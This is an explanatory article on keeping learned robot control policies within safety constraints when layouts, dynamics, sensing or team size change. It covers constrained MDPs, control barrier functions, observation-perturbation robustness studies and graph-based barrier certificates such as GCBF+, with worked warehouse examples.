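# Keeping learned robot policies within safety constraints under new conditions and in larger teams

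## Safety constraints, learned robot policies and changed conditions

Safe robot learning is the branch of robotics that studies controllers learned from data or by trial and error that must still respect limits, such as a minimum distance from people. A learned controller is usually called a policy. It is a rule, in most cases a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into an action. A policy can stay within its limits throughout training and break them afterwards because the building, the robot itself or the number of other robots has changed. Researchers disagree about how to prevent this. Most of their evidence comes from simulated navigation and small drones, which differ considerably from loaded machines working among people.

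A warehouse delivery robot, for example, carries bins from the shelves to a packing station through aisles it shares with people and other robots. Ten times a second, its policy, a neural network, might receive the robot's position and speed, the location of its goal and distances from a laser scanner, and return a velocity command. Engineers commonly train such a policy by reinforcement learning. An algorithm runs the robot through many episodes (here, deliveries), scores each with a numerical reward and adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They do this in simulation, where a crash does no damage.

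Deployment begins when engineers copy the finished network onto the real robot, and the transfer is zero-shot if they do no further training there. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, in ten-second simulated episodes with random changes to thrust, drag and command delay. The policy then avoided approaching obstacles on the real drone without retraining.

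### What counts as safe

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways to write a safety constraint into reinforcement learning. The most popular is a limit on expected accumulated cost. It turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a cost alongside the reward. In the warehouse the cost $c$ could be 1 for every time step that the robot spends within half a metre of a person, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

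$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_r^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $H$ is the last step of the episode. The discount factors $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ give later steps less weight, and $\xi$ is the threshold, which acts as a safety budget. Wachi and colleagues explain that this formulation is popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum.

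A different requirement is that the probability of reaching even one unsafe state during the episode must not exceed some $\delta$. A stricter one is that $c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi$ must hold at every step $t$ with probability 1. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a CMDP with this kind of hard condition a state-wise CMDP. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank such formulations by strength, with the every-step condition at the top, the probability limit below it, and the limit on expected cost in the lowest level, where training only encourages safety.

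A small example shows how much these conditions can differ. Suppose the CMDP constraint allows an average of one unsafe step per delivery, without discounting. Policy A keeps clear of people in 95 out of 100 deliveries but spends ten steps too close to someone in each of the other five. It averages 0.5 unsafe steps per delivery, half the limit, so it meets the CMDP constraint but fails the every-step condition. Policy B takes one unsafe step in half of its deliveries. Its average is also 0.5, but its probability of violation is 50%, compared with 5% for policy A. A 10% limit on that probability would admit A and exclude B.

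A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of violation, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability at or below 1%, but limiting it to 1 doesn't constrain the probability. Mestres and colleagues trained with a limit on cumulative cost that implies the probability limit, because using the probability limit directly tended to stall learning in their experiments, possibly because the signal is so sparse. Discounting weakens the implication by giving late violations little weight. By their formula, a 5% limit over a 100-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99 loosens to about 8.6%, and over 1,000 steps the bound is no longer informative.

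All these averages and probabilities also depend on the starting positions and the dynamics. Policy A's figure of 0.5, for example, applies to the simulated warehouse.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

An average over episodes does not determine which commands are acceptable right now. A control barrier function (CBF) does. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a robot whose state $x$ changes according to $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. They choose a smooth function $h$ that is non-negative exactly on the set of safe states. It is a CBF if, in every state, some permitted command achieves

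$$\dot h(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under that command and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$.

Suppose the delivery robot drives straight at a shelf from distance $d$ (in metres), must stay half a metre away, and can set its speed $v$ directly. Then $h=d-0.5$ and $\dot h=-v$. With the simplest choice, $\alpha(h)=h$, the inequality becomes $v\le d-0.5$. The robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second when it is two metres from the shelf and at 0.5 when it is one metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. The permitted speed falls with the safety margin and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set, so the robot cannot cross it. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot over the edge, $h$ is negative and the inequality forces it to back away. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage. They also explain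 why earlier conditions were too strict. A rule that $h$ must never decrease is safe, but it would forbid the robot ever to move closer to a shelf.

The same inequality yields a safety filter. A nominal controller, which may be the learned policy, proposes a command $u_{\text{nom}}$ with the task alone in view. At each control step the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program:

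$$u^*(x)=\arg\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}(x)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side of the constraint is $\dot h$ written out, so the program returns the command nearest the nominal one that satisfies the CBF condition. If the nominal controller proposes 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at two metres from the shelf and cuts it to 0.5 metres per second at one metre. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this program with a linear $\alpha$, as in the shelf example, and notes that its results require only that a robot which starts in the safe set stays there.

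Real robots cannot change speed instantly. At 1 metre per second, a robot that can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. A function of distance alone is then not a valid CBF, and $h$ has to include the braking distance. Even with a sensible $h$, the program can lack a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study the case where safety conditions conflict with actuator limits. This conflict is a particular risk in teams. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, point out that when a robot has one condition per neighbour, there may be no command within its limits that satisfies them all.

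### What can change

The filter's constraint depends on the robot model, given by $f$ and $g$, and a CMDP policy reflects the simulator it was trained in. Brunke and colleagues list the usual sources of trouble: a payload of unknown mass, imperfectly modelled dynamics, noisy sensors, and other agents whose plans the robot can't access. For a fleet, it helps to divide the changes into finer categories.

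| Change | In the warehouse | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Shelves move and an aisle narrows | Which positions are safe, and where deliveries start |
| Dynamics | A heavy bin lengthens the braking distance | How a command changes the robot's state |
| Disturbances | The floor is uneven, or a door swings into the robot | Forces beyond the robot's own commands |
| Sensing | Dust settles on the laser scanner | What the policy receives in a given state |
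| Behaviour of other agents | People hurry, or a new supplier's robots give way differently | How the things to avoid will move |
| Number of agents | The fleet grows from 8 robots to 32 | The size of the whole system |
| Density | The same fleet works in a smaller hall | How many robots are close by at once |

The number of robots in a team is easy to confuse with their density. If each robot can sense others within two metres, eight robots spread evenly over 100 square metres have about one neighbour each in range, and so do thirty-two robots spread over 400 square metres. Thirty-two robots in 100 square metres have about four neighbours each, which may have been rare in the policy's training. A test with a thousand agents is therefore difficult to interpret without the floor area.

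Conditions can change before a task begins or while it is under way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, separates 22 static shifts, including changes of camera, calibration and scene, that are in place before the task begins from runtime shifts that a trigger introduces while the robot is working. Static shifts test whether a policy generalises, and runtime shifts test whether it can adapt and recover. A bin that someone drops onto the delivery robot halfway down an aisle is a runtime shift. Conditions can also change gradually. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe a drone whose slowly degrading actuators make its learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate.

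### A new draw or a new distribution

A warehouse that the policy has never met need not be a change of distribution. If the simulator generates floor plans at random and training uses 200 of them, the next plan from the same generator is only a new draw. A hall with curved aisles, which the generator never produces, is out-of-distribution (OOD). Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this separation for single agents, and call both cases zero-shot generalisation as long as the policy gets no training or data from the test environments. (They also use the abbreviation CMDP, for a contextual Markov decision process, which is something else.)

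A new draw from the same distribution is a milder test than a change in distribution, but Kirk and colleagues report that policies often fail even when only the random seed that sets up the environment has changed. One reason, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that a finite training set represents rare inputs poorly, so a model can go wrong on them even when training and deployment follow the same distribution.

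The distribution can change without the robot meeting any unfamiliar situations. Suppose policy A from the earlier example passes too close to people only when an aisle is crowded, and that 5% of deliveries met a crowded aisle in training. If the share rises to 20% in the busy season, expected cost rises from 0.5 unsafe steps to 2, twice the budget, even though the policy and the kinds of aisle are the same. Many other changes are harmless. A repainted wall may alter every camera image and leave the driving as safe as before, so *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) aims for a detector that does not flag such shifts.

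The gap between training and deployment also appears outside robotics. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe learning algorithms on simulated diabetes care. They found that policies that met their constraints in training often violated safety requirements on unseen patients. The study covered simulated patients and did not measure violation rates in warehouses.

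### Many robots, one training run

One computer could in principle control the whole fleet using complete information about it, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution (some authors write "distributed"). The algorithm has access to every agent in the simulator during training, but after deployment each robot acts on its own observations.

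In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train all agents in a single simulated environment. They pool the agents' experience into one training objective, which rewards commands that satisfy a local version of the CBF conditions. At run time, each agent's policy uses only its own state and those of its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also train the agents together and run each policy on local information, with a barrier function defined on the graph of neighbouring robots.

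A drawback of this arrangement is that each robot's safety now depends on what its neighbours do. Qin and colleagues compare their learned barrier functions to a contract among the agents, but that contract does not cover a forklift driver or a robot from another supplier. They also caution that their theoretical error bound covers fresh data from the training distribution but not deployment, where the policy's own actions help determine which states come next.

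Researchers disagree about how to keep learned policies safe when conditions change. Some learn a certificate, such as a CBF, over each robot's local neighbourhood, reasoning that a large fleet involves the same kinds of local encounter as a small one. Others build the constraint into training and vary the simulated conditions widely, so that the policy is trained on changes like those it will meet. A third group fixes a range of dynamics or disturbances in advance, called an uncertainty set, and seeks a guarantee for the worst case within it. A fourth group uses a safety filter or a similar mechanism to correct the policy's actions as the robot moves.

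## Why a policy that was safe in training can break its constraints later

At least six mechanisms can cause a policy that met its constraints in training to break them later. Some involve a change in the surroundings or the robot, while others can be triggered by just a dirty sensor or a crowded corner. They often act together, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### An average can hide the bad cases

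In the crowded-aisle example, a different mix of familiar situations was enough to break a limit on expected cost. Likewise, a policy might have a cost of 10 per delivery on 10% of its training floors and zero on the others. Its mean cost is then 1, which meets a limit of 1. If 40% of the floors at a new site are high-cost, the mean rises to 4, above the limit.

Constrained optimisation pushes a policy to use its whole budget, as the policy in the example does. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a problem "tempting" if some policy that breaks the constraint earns more reward than the best policy that keeps it. They prove that in a tempting problem the expected cost of the optimal policy equals the threshold. If the best safe policy left part of its budget unused, the robot could toss a weighted coin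 before each delivery and occasionally follow the unsafe but better-rewarded policy. With a small enough chance of doing so, expected cost would stay within the limit and expected reward would rise, so the original policy can't have been the best. An optimal policy therefore has no slack, and in the example any share of bad floors above 10% breaks the limit.

Real training runs stop short of the optimum. The standard policies that Liu and colleagues trained with a cost limit of 5 had average costs between 0 and about 4.6 across six simulated tasks. How far a policy's cost falls below the limit therefore depends partly on the task and on how training happened to go.

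### Changed dynamics use up the margin

A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can decelerate at 4 metres per second squared needs $2^2/(2\times 4)=0.5$ metres to stop. In training it learns to brake 0.6 metres from an obstacle, leaving 0.1 metres to spare. A heavy load then cuts its deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, and stopping takes 0.8 metres. If the policy receives no information about the load, it still brakes at 0.6 metres, and the robot hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2^2-2\times 2.5\times 0.6}=1$ metre per second.

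When the loaded robot is 0.7 metres from the obstacle and driving straight at it at full speed, it can't brake in time to avoid a collision. A robot at distance $d$ with deceleration $a$ can stop in time only if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2ad}$. The load reduces $a$, so at 0.6 metres the limit falls from about 2.2 to 1.7 metres per second. Without the load, the robot could stop in time from speeds between those limits, but with it, it can't. A cost that counts only collisions stays at zero until the robot hits the obstacle, so it gives no warning.

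Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, build their method on this distinction between being safe now and being recoverable. They choose a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to rest, and write $\varphi_b(\tau;x)$ for the state that it produces after time $\tau$, starting from $x$. The state $x$ is recoverable over a horizon $T$ if

$$h(\varphi_b(\tau;x))\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } \tau\in[0,T], \qquad \varphi_b(T;x)\in C_B$$

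where $h$ is the safety function and $C_B$ is a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. An ordinary CBF filter that looks only at present clearance can approve a command that leads out of this recoverable set. Backup filters check the manoeuvre before they approve a command, but their prediction also depends on the assumed deceleration. A filter that assumes 4 metres per second squared would approve the loaded robot's approach.

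Giving a policy the new dynamics as input may not be enough either. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, trained simulated point and car robots while varying gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the policies on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with additional obstacles. Six existing safe learning algorithms received the true values as input but had not trained on values in the test range. Two of them kept violations low only by giving up reward, and most of the others varied widely between training runs and didn't balance reward and safety consistently. Because the test also added obstacles, the results don't show how much of this came from the dynamics alone.

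### The policy's own actions lead it away from its data

Engineers record a robot driving down the middle of an aisle and train a network on the recordings. The network chooses a poor command in 1% of the recorded situations. If errors occur independently, a run of 100 steps contains at least one with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. That error moves the robot off-centre, where there are few recordings, so the 1% figure no longer applies. Another error is now more likely, and it can carry the robot further out.

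This feedback limits what a statistical guarantee can cover. Qin and colleagues derive a bound for their learned barrier functions and policies that depends on the number of training trajectories, the richness of the function classes and the margin by which the CBF conditions hold on those trajectories. The bound does not cover closed-loop data from deployment, and they leave a guarantee for that case to future work.

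In practice, Qin and colleagues address this by alternating between running the current policy in the simulator to collect data and updating the policy on those data. Once the policy has settled, the training data come from nearly the same policy that will be deployed, and they judge the remaining shift to be negligible. That is reasonable for the shift that the policy causes in its own simulator, but the procedure can't supply data from a narrower aisle or a denser team, where the same policy will visit other states.

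### Errors in what the robot observes

A policy might have a robot pass people at 52 centimetres when the limit is 50. If dust on the scanner makes every distance read 5 centimetres too long, the robot passes at 47. The robot's dynamics and the building haven't changed, and the policy is giving the right command for the reading it receives.

Liu and colleagues tested how badly small observation errors can affect safety, using attacks that alter the observation within a small fixed range $\epsilon$ and leave the true state unchanged. They trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" to run between two boundaries under a speed limit, or to circle inside a safe region. In the running task, the standard car policy had an average cost of 0.16 per episode. An attack designed to maximize cost, which changed each observed quantity by at most 0.05, raised that average to 184 per 200-step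 episode.

An attack that aimed for the highest reward did just as much damage, and on the running ant it did more (a cost of 121 compared with 66). Any policy that earns more reward than the optimal safe one must break the constraint, so an attack that raises the reward far enough makes the robot violate it. The failure is also hard to notice, since speed and progress look normal or better than normal. Attacks that aimed to lower the reward kept costs within the limit in the tasks where they were tested. A robustness test that measures only task performance can therefore miss the errors that matter for safety.

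Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from corrupting a single observation, in state $s$:

$$\text{added cost}\;\le\; 2\,C_m\,\epsilon L\,\Big[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}+p_s\Big]$$

The added cost is the increase in expected discounted cost. $L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A smoother policy and more distance from danger both lower the limit, but it is loose. If the corruption can shift the action probabilities by 1% ($L\epsilon=0.01$), $C_m$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.995, as in the experiments, the limit on the cost added by a single bad reading is nearly 4, against a budget of 5.

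Training under attack restored much of the safety but lowered reward. For the running car, the cost under attack fell to 0.04 or less, and reward without an attack dropped by about a tenth. For the circling car, reward dropped by about two fifths. The running drone still averaged a cost of 13.5 under one combination of training and attack, over its limit of 5. These attacks approximate a worst case, and ordinary sensor noise is usually milder. Random errors within the same range raised costs much less in most tasks.

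Real sensor errors, such as those caused by dust, often persist from one moment to the next. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, therefore studied attacks in which each perturbation stays close to the previous one and can grow over time. In their task with a simulated ball that moves in a circle, a policy trained with random noise had a cost of 1.2 under random noise and 73 under the correlated attack. Under the same correlated attack, a policy trained against the highest-cost attack had a cost of 25, and one trained with their own method had a cost of 3.8. Against the highest-cost attack, however, their method did worse than the policy trained for that attack (15.6 compared with 8.6). For a car on the same circular task, their method had almost no advantage over standard training under the correlated attack. The figures need independent replication because three entries for the ball's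 running task, including their standard deviations, match entries for other robots and tasks in Liu and colleagues' table to two decimals.

Researchers also disagree about the best defence. One alternative to training under attack (adversarial training) is to penalise the policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. Liu and colleagues found that this penalty helped on the running-car task but failed on most others, and that adversarial training was better. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for attackers without access to the controller's internals. In that setting, the penalty reduced the harm, and adversarial training protected inconsistently. A policy's robustness to one kind of sensor error is weak evidence that it will withstand another.

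### More neighbours bring constraints that can conflict

A robot moves along a narrow aisle and sets its velocity $u$, with forward as positive. A second robot approaches from behind at 0.5 metres per second, with 0.3 metres to spare beyond the minimum gap. Under the simple CBF condition from the shelf example, the spare distance may shrink no faster than its own size per second, so the first robot needs $u-0.5\ge -0.3$, or $u\ge 0.2$. A third robot approaches from the front at 0.5 metres per second, with 0.4 metres to spare, so the first robot also needs $-0.5-u\ge -0.4$, or $u\le -0.1$.

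The robot can satisfy either condition alone, but no velocity satisfies both. A controller that minimises the sum of squared violations would choose a velocity of 0.05, which violates each condition by 0.15. No robots have collided yet, but both gaps are closing faster than the safety condition allows. In this aisle, a solution exists only when the two spare distances add up to at least the speed at which the outer robots approach each other. Here they add up to 0.7, and the approach speed is 1.

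In an open hall a robot can also move sideways, so it takes more neighbours to create a conflict. Density determines how often that many are in range. In the earlier example, a robot had an average of one neighbour in range when eight robots shared 100 square metres, and four when thirty-two did. If robots are scattered at random, the chance of having four or more neighbours in range is about 2% in the sparse hall and 57% in the dense one. A policy trained in the sparse hall has therefore had little practice with situations it would face more than half the time in the dense one.

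Proofs for learned barrier functions generally assume that the barrier conditions can be met. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption may well fail when the system is too complex or the networks are not expressive enough. Their theorem then no longer applies, and safety depends on how well the policy balances those conditions.

### Policies depend on the habits of their training partners

Two delivery robots drive towards each other at 1 metre per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Each needs half a metre to stop, so a gap of 1 metre is enough if both brake. After training together, both brake at a gap of 1.2 metres and stop 20 centimetres apart. One of them then meets a forklift that approaches at the same speed and doesn't brake. The robot again brakes at a gap of 1.2 metres, but in the second it takes to stop, it would travel half a metre and the forklift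 1 metre, so they collide.

Nothing in the training score distinguishes a robot that is safe because of its own caution from one that is safe because its partners give way. When all agents learn together, relying on a partner's braking costs nothing and saves time. The same dependence appears in the condition that Qin and colleagues require of each agent $i$:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_i}\,\dot s_i}_{\text{own motion}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial o_i}\,\dot o_i}_{\text{motion of neighbours}}\ge-\alpha(h_i)$$

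Here $s_i$ is the agent's state and $o_i$ is its observation of its neighbours. The agent's command controls its state's rate of change, $\dot s_i$, but the observation's rate of change, $\dot o_i$, depends on how the neighbours move. Because $\dot o_i$ has no explicit formula, training evaluates it from the simulated partners. The proof that the whole team stays safe requires every agent to satisfy its own version of the condition.

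Partners' behaviour can worsen or resolve a conflict between neighbours. In the narrow aisle, if the two outer robots had each slowed to 0.35 metres per second, the conditions would have become $u\ge 0.05$ and $u\le 0.05$, leaving the middle robot exactly one safe velocity. Training with partners that always slowed in time would not have taught a policy to avoid the aisle.

### How large the gap was for simulated patients

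The most direct measurement of the gap between training and deployment comes from the diabetes study mentioned earlier, which used simulated patients rather than robots. Kwon and colleagues trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals. Patients respond differently to insulin, and the policy does not receive the parameters that determine the response, so the shift resembles an unknown load on a robot. The study covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine groups, the researchers trained eight algorithms on a single patient in one-day episodes. They then tested the policies, without retraining, on nine unseen patients per diabetes type in seven-day episodes.

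Two measures of safety were the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and a risk index that penalises low glucose most heavily. The targets were more than 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, with 83% to 89% of the time in range and a risk index of 3.3 to 4.8. The same seven missed both targets on unseen patients, with 74% to 78% of the time in range and a risk index of 5.7 to 6.6. The eighth, PCPO, performed poorly on both groups, with 37% of the time in range on the training patients and 39% on the unseen ones.

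Kwon and colleagues describe the loss as more than 10%, but their table lists losses of 8.4 and 8.9 percentage points for two of the seven. The study design is also severe, because a policy trained on one patient has no way to learn how patients differ. The figures are therefore weak evidence about policies trained on many patients.

The team then added a shield, a probabilistic safety filter. A learned model, which adapts to the patient from recent readings, predicts glucose over the coming period for each of the policy's most likely doses combined with each meal option. If a prediction falls below 80 or rises too high, the shield makes that recommendation less likely. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. The margin between 80 and the clinical limit of 70 allows for prediction error. If the model overestimates glucose by no more than 10 with probability $1-\alpha$,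 an approved action keeps glucose at or above 70 over the forecast period with at least that probability.

Shielding helped in most cases, though unevenly. In type 2 patients with a pump, time in range rose by about 14 percentage points for two algorithms. In type 1 patients, it rose by an average of 4.5 points across the eight algorithms, according to the table (the text gives 6.1, which is roughly the average without the two that didn't improve). In type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose for all eight, but glucose became more variable under three of them. Of the 24 shielded averages, one for each algorithm and diabetes type, 14 met both targets. The shield could do little for PCPO because it reweights the policy's own proposals, and most of those were bad. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did harm because it overcorrected high glucose and then had to treat the resulting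 low, which produced large swings.

### A similar gap in robots

Cinun and Hu made a similar comparison for robots, but changed the layout instead of the dynamics. They used a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 that navigates a 15-metre square by laser scanner, and trained policies on five maps with round obstacles. The three unseen maps differ increasingly from the training maps. The low-shift map has more obstacles in similar rows and swaps the start and goal regions, and the medium-shift map narrows the passages. The high-shift map adds obstacles of other sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall, with each method's safety filter on.

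| Method | Training maps | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Nav, learned navigation for legged robots | 8.8 | 6.2 | 49.4 | 100.0 |
| CBF-RL, a CBF filter plus a reward for safe behaviour | 9.3 | 25.2 | 36.6 | 53.6 |
| CBF-CF, a filter on current safety only | 8.0 | 31.0 | 51.6 | 66.2 |
| SAFTER, a filter that checks recoverability | 0.3 | 1.2 | 11.4 | 38.6 |

The first three methods had similar failure rates on the training maps, between 8% and 9.3%, but their rates on the high-shift map ranged from 54% to 100%. Performance in training was therefore a poor guide to which method would cope with the change. SEA-Nav did slightly better on the low-shift map than in training, so an unfamiliar map isn't always harder. SAFTER had the lowest failure rate on every map, but it still failed in more than a third of high-shift episodes, and its developers chose the maps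 and ran the comparison.

Cinun and Hu also ran 30 trials on each of two real layouts. SAFTER reached the goal in 22 and 23 of them, SEA-Nav in 17 and 4, CBF-CF in 17 and 5, and CBF-RL in 19 and 0. Sensing and dynamics changed along with the layout when moving to a real robot, so these trials can't separate the mechanisms. The hardware results also include only success rates. CBF-RL ran out of time in 14% to 17% of its episodes on the unseen simulated maps, so in some of its failed real trials the robot may have stopped or wandered without hitting anything.

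## The case for certificates built on local interactions

When two robots collide in a hall of a thousand, the cause is usually the two robots themselves and perhaps a few nearby ones that left them no room. If each robot obeys a safety condition that involves only itself and whatever is within its sensing radius, and the condition is strict enough to rule out a collision with anything in that radius, then no robot in the hall collides, however many there are. Engineers would have to find the condition only once, for a neighbourhood, and could then add robots without retraining. The condition also applies at every moment, unlike a limit on expected cost.

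### Barriers between pairs of robots

Engineers wrote such conditions by hand before anyone learned them from data. Qin and colleagues trace barrier functions for swarms to work by Borrmann, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt in 2015. The basic version gives each pair of robots its own barrier,

$$h_{ij}=\|p_i-p_j\|^2-(2r)^2$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the robots' positions and $r$ is the radius of a circle that encloses one robot. How fast $h_{ij}$ changes depends on both robots' commands, so a central computer could choose the two together. The decentralised version splits the condition in half instead. Suppose two delivery robots drive towards each other with 0.6 metres to spare. Under the simple rule from the shelf example, the gap may shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second. If each robot keeps its own speed to 0.3, the pair satisfies the rule without exchanging a message. A shelf can't take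 on half the duty, so there the robot bears the whole condition.

Robots that control their acceleration need a barrier that accounts for braking. If each can brake at $u_{\max}$ and the gap closes at speed $v_{ij}$, one choice is

$$h_{ij}=\sqrt{4u_{\max}\big(\|p_i-p_j\|-2r\big)}-v_{ij}$$

When two robots drive toward each other at 1 metre per second each, the gap between them closes at 2 metres per second. If each can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the barrier reaches zero at a gap of 1 metre, the distance they need to stop when both brake.

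In a crowd, several pairwise conditions can together leave a robot with no permitted command, as in the narrow aisle. A fallback rule can make the robot brake as hard as possible whenever this happens. When Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in simulation, nearly all robots stayed safe, but many never reached their goals. Even the pairwise formula is hard to write down for drones, because their ability to stop depends on their tilt and rotation as well as their speed.

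### Learning the barrier and the policy together

Qin and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network and trained it jointly with the policy. Agent $i$'s barrier $h_i$ must be non-negative in starting states and negative in dangerous ones. Wherever it is non-negative, it must also satisfy the rate condition given earlier. Their loss function adds up the violations:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\sum_{\text{start}}[\kappa-h_i]_+ +\sum_{\text{dangerous}}[\kappa+h_i]_+ +\sum_{h_i\ge 0}\big[\kappa-\dot h_i-\alpha(h_i)\big]_+$$

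Here $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero, and $\kappa=0.01$ is a small margin. A further term, weighted by 0.1, pulls the policy towards a conventional controller that heads for the goal. The training algorithm estimates $\dot h_i$ by comparing $h_i$ at two successive time steps, so the estimate includes the neighbours' motion. Because the algorithm adjusts both networks at once, it can reduce a violation by changing the policy's command or by reshaping the barrier.

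The number of neighbours varies, but an ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length. Qin and colleagues pass each neighbour's state through the same layer to get a list of features, then keep only the largest value of each feature. If three neighbours yield (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3), the result is (0.7, 0.9) regardless of their order. A fourth neighbour changes the result only if one of its features exceeds the current maximum for that feature. The same network can therefore handle one neighbour or thirty, and each robot added to the team can run a copy of it. Qin and colleagues trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024. They acknowledge that the agents are not always safe, because the barrier conditions can fail in states that training did not sample.

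When a neighbour comes into range, the loss function can penalise a drop in $h_i$ that no command could have prevented. If the arrival lowers $h_i$ from 0.5 to 0.4 within a single time step of 0.03 seconds, the estimated rate is about −3.3 per second, while the condition with $\alpha(h)=h$ allows no less than −0.5. Zhang and colleagues point to this neglect of changing neighbourhoods as a cause of failure. They also object that the network doesn't distinguish robots from obstacles. A policy that treats every neighbour as an obstacle is too cautious, and one that treats walls as robots acts as if they will move out of the way.

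### A barrier that stays smooth when neighbours change

GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues' method, represents the team as a graph. The nodes are the robots and the points where their laser beams hit obstacles, and each node is labelled with its type. Each robot has an incoming edge from every node within its sensing radius $R$. The edge carries the relative position and, where the dynamics require it, the relative velocity. A graph neural network (GNN), which accepts any number of edges, computes one barrier value $h$ per robot. Each robot therefore has a single condition to satisfy for its whole neighbourhood, though its command also affects its neighbours' conditions.

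The definition of a graph control barrier function (GCBF) adds two requirements to the usual CBF condition. Write $\bar x_{\mathcal N_i}$ for the states of robot $i$ and its neighbours, and $\mathcal N_i^{<R}$ for the neighbours strictly inside the sensing radius. Then

$$h(\bar x_{\mathcal N_i})=h(\bar x_{\mathcal N_i^{<R}}),\qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}=0\ \text{ whenever } \|p_i-p_j\|\ge R$$

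The equation on the left keeps $h$ from jumping when a neighbour crosses the sensing radius, and the one on the right does the same for its rate of change. A weighted sum can satisfy both:

$$h_i=A\Big(\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,B_{ij}\Big)$$

Here the sum runs over robot $i$'s neighbours. One network turns the states of robots $i$ and $j$ into the features $B_{ij}$, a second network $A$ turns the weighted sum into the barrier value, and the weight $w_{ij}$ falls to zero at distance $R$. For a neighbour at distance $d$, the weight $(1-d^2/R^2)^2$ would work, because both its value and its slope are zero at $d=R$. The simpler weight $1-d/R$ also reaches zero there, but its slope changes abruptly, so $\dot h$ would jump when a moving neighbour came within range.

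GCBF+ uses graph attention instead of fixing such a formula in advance. A small network scores each neighbour, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The loss function does not force these weights to approach zero at the sensing radius, but Zhang and colleagues plotted them along several trajectories and found that they did. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, however, so the trained network meets the two requirements only approximately.

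### Labels, losses and a teacher

Training needs examples of states in which $h$ should be positive. These states must be free of collisions, and the agents must still be able to avoid a collision from them. To find them, GCBF+ runs the current policy forward for $T$ steps from each state and labels the state safe if no collision occurs. It labels states already in collision unsafe and leaves the rest, from which the current policy crashes within $T$ steps, unlabeled.

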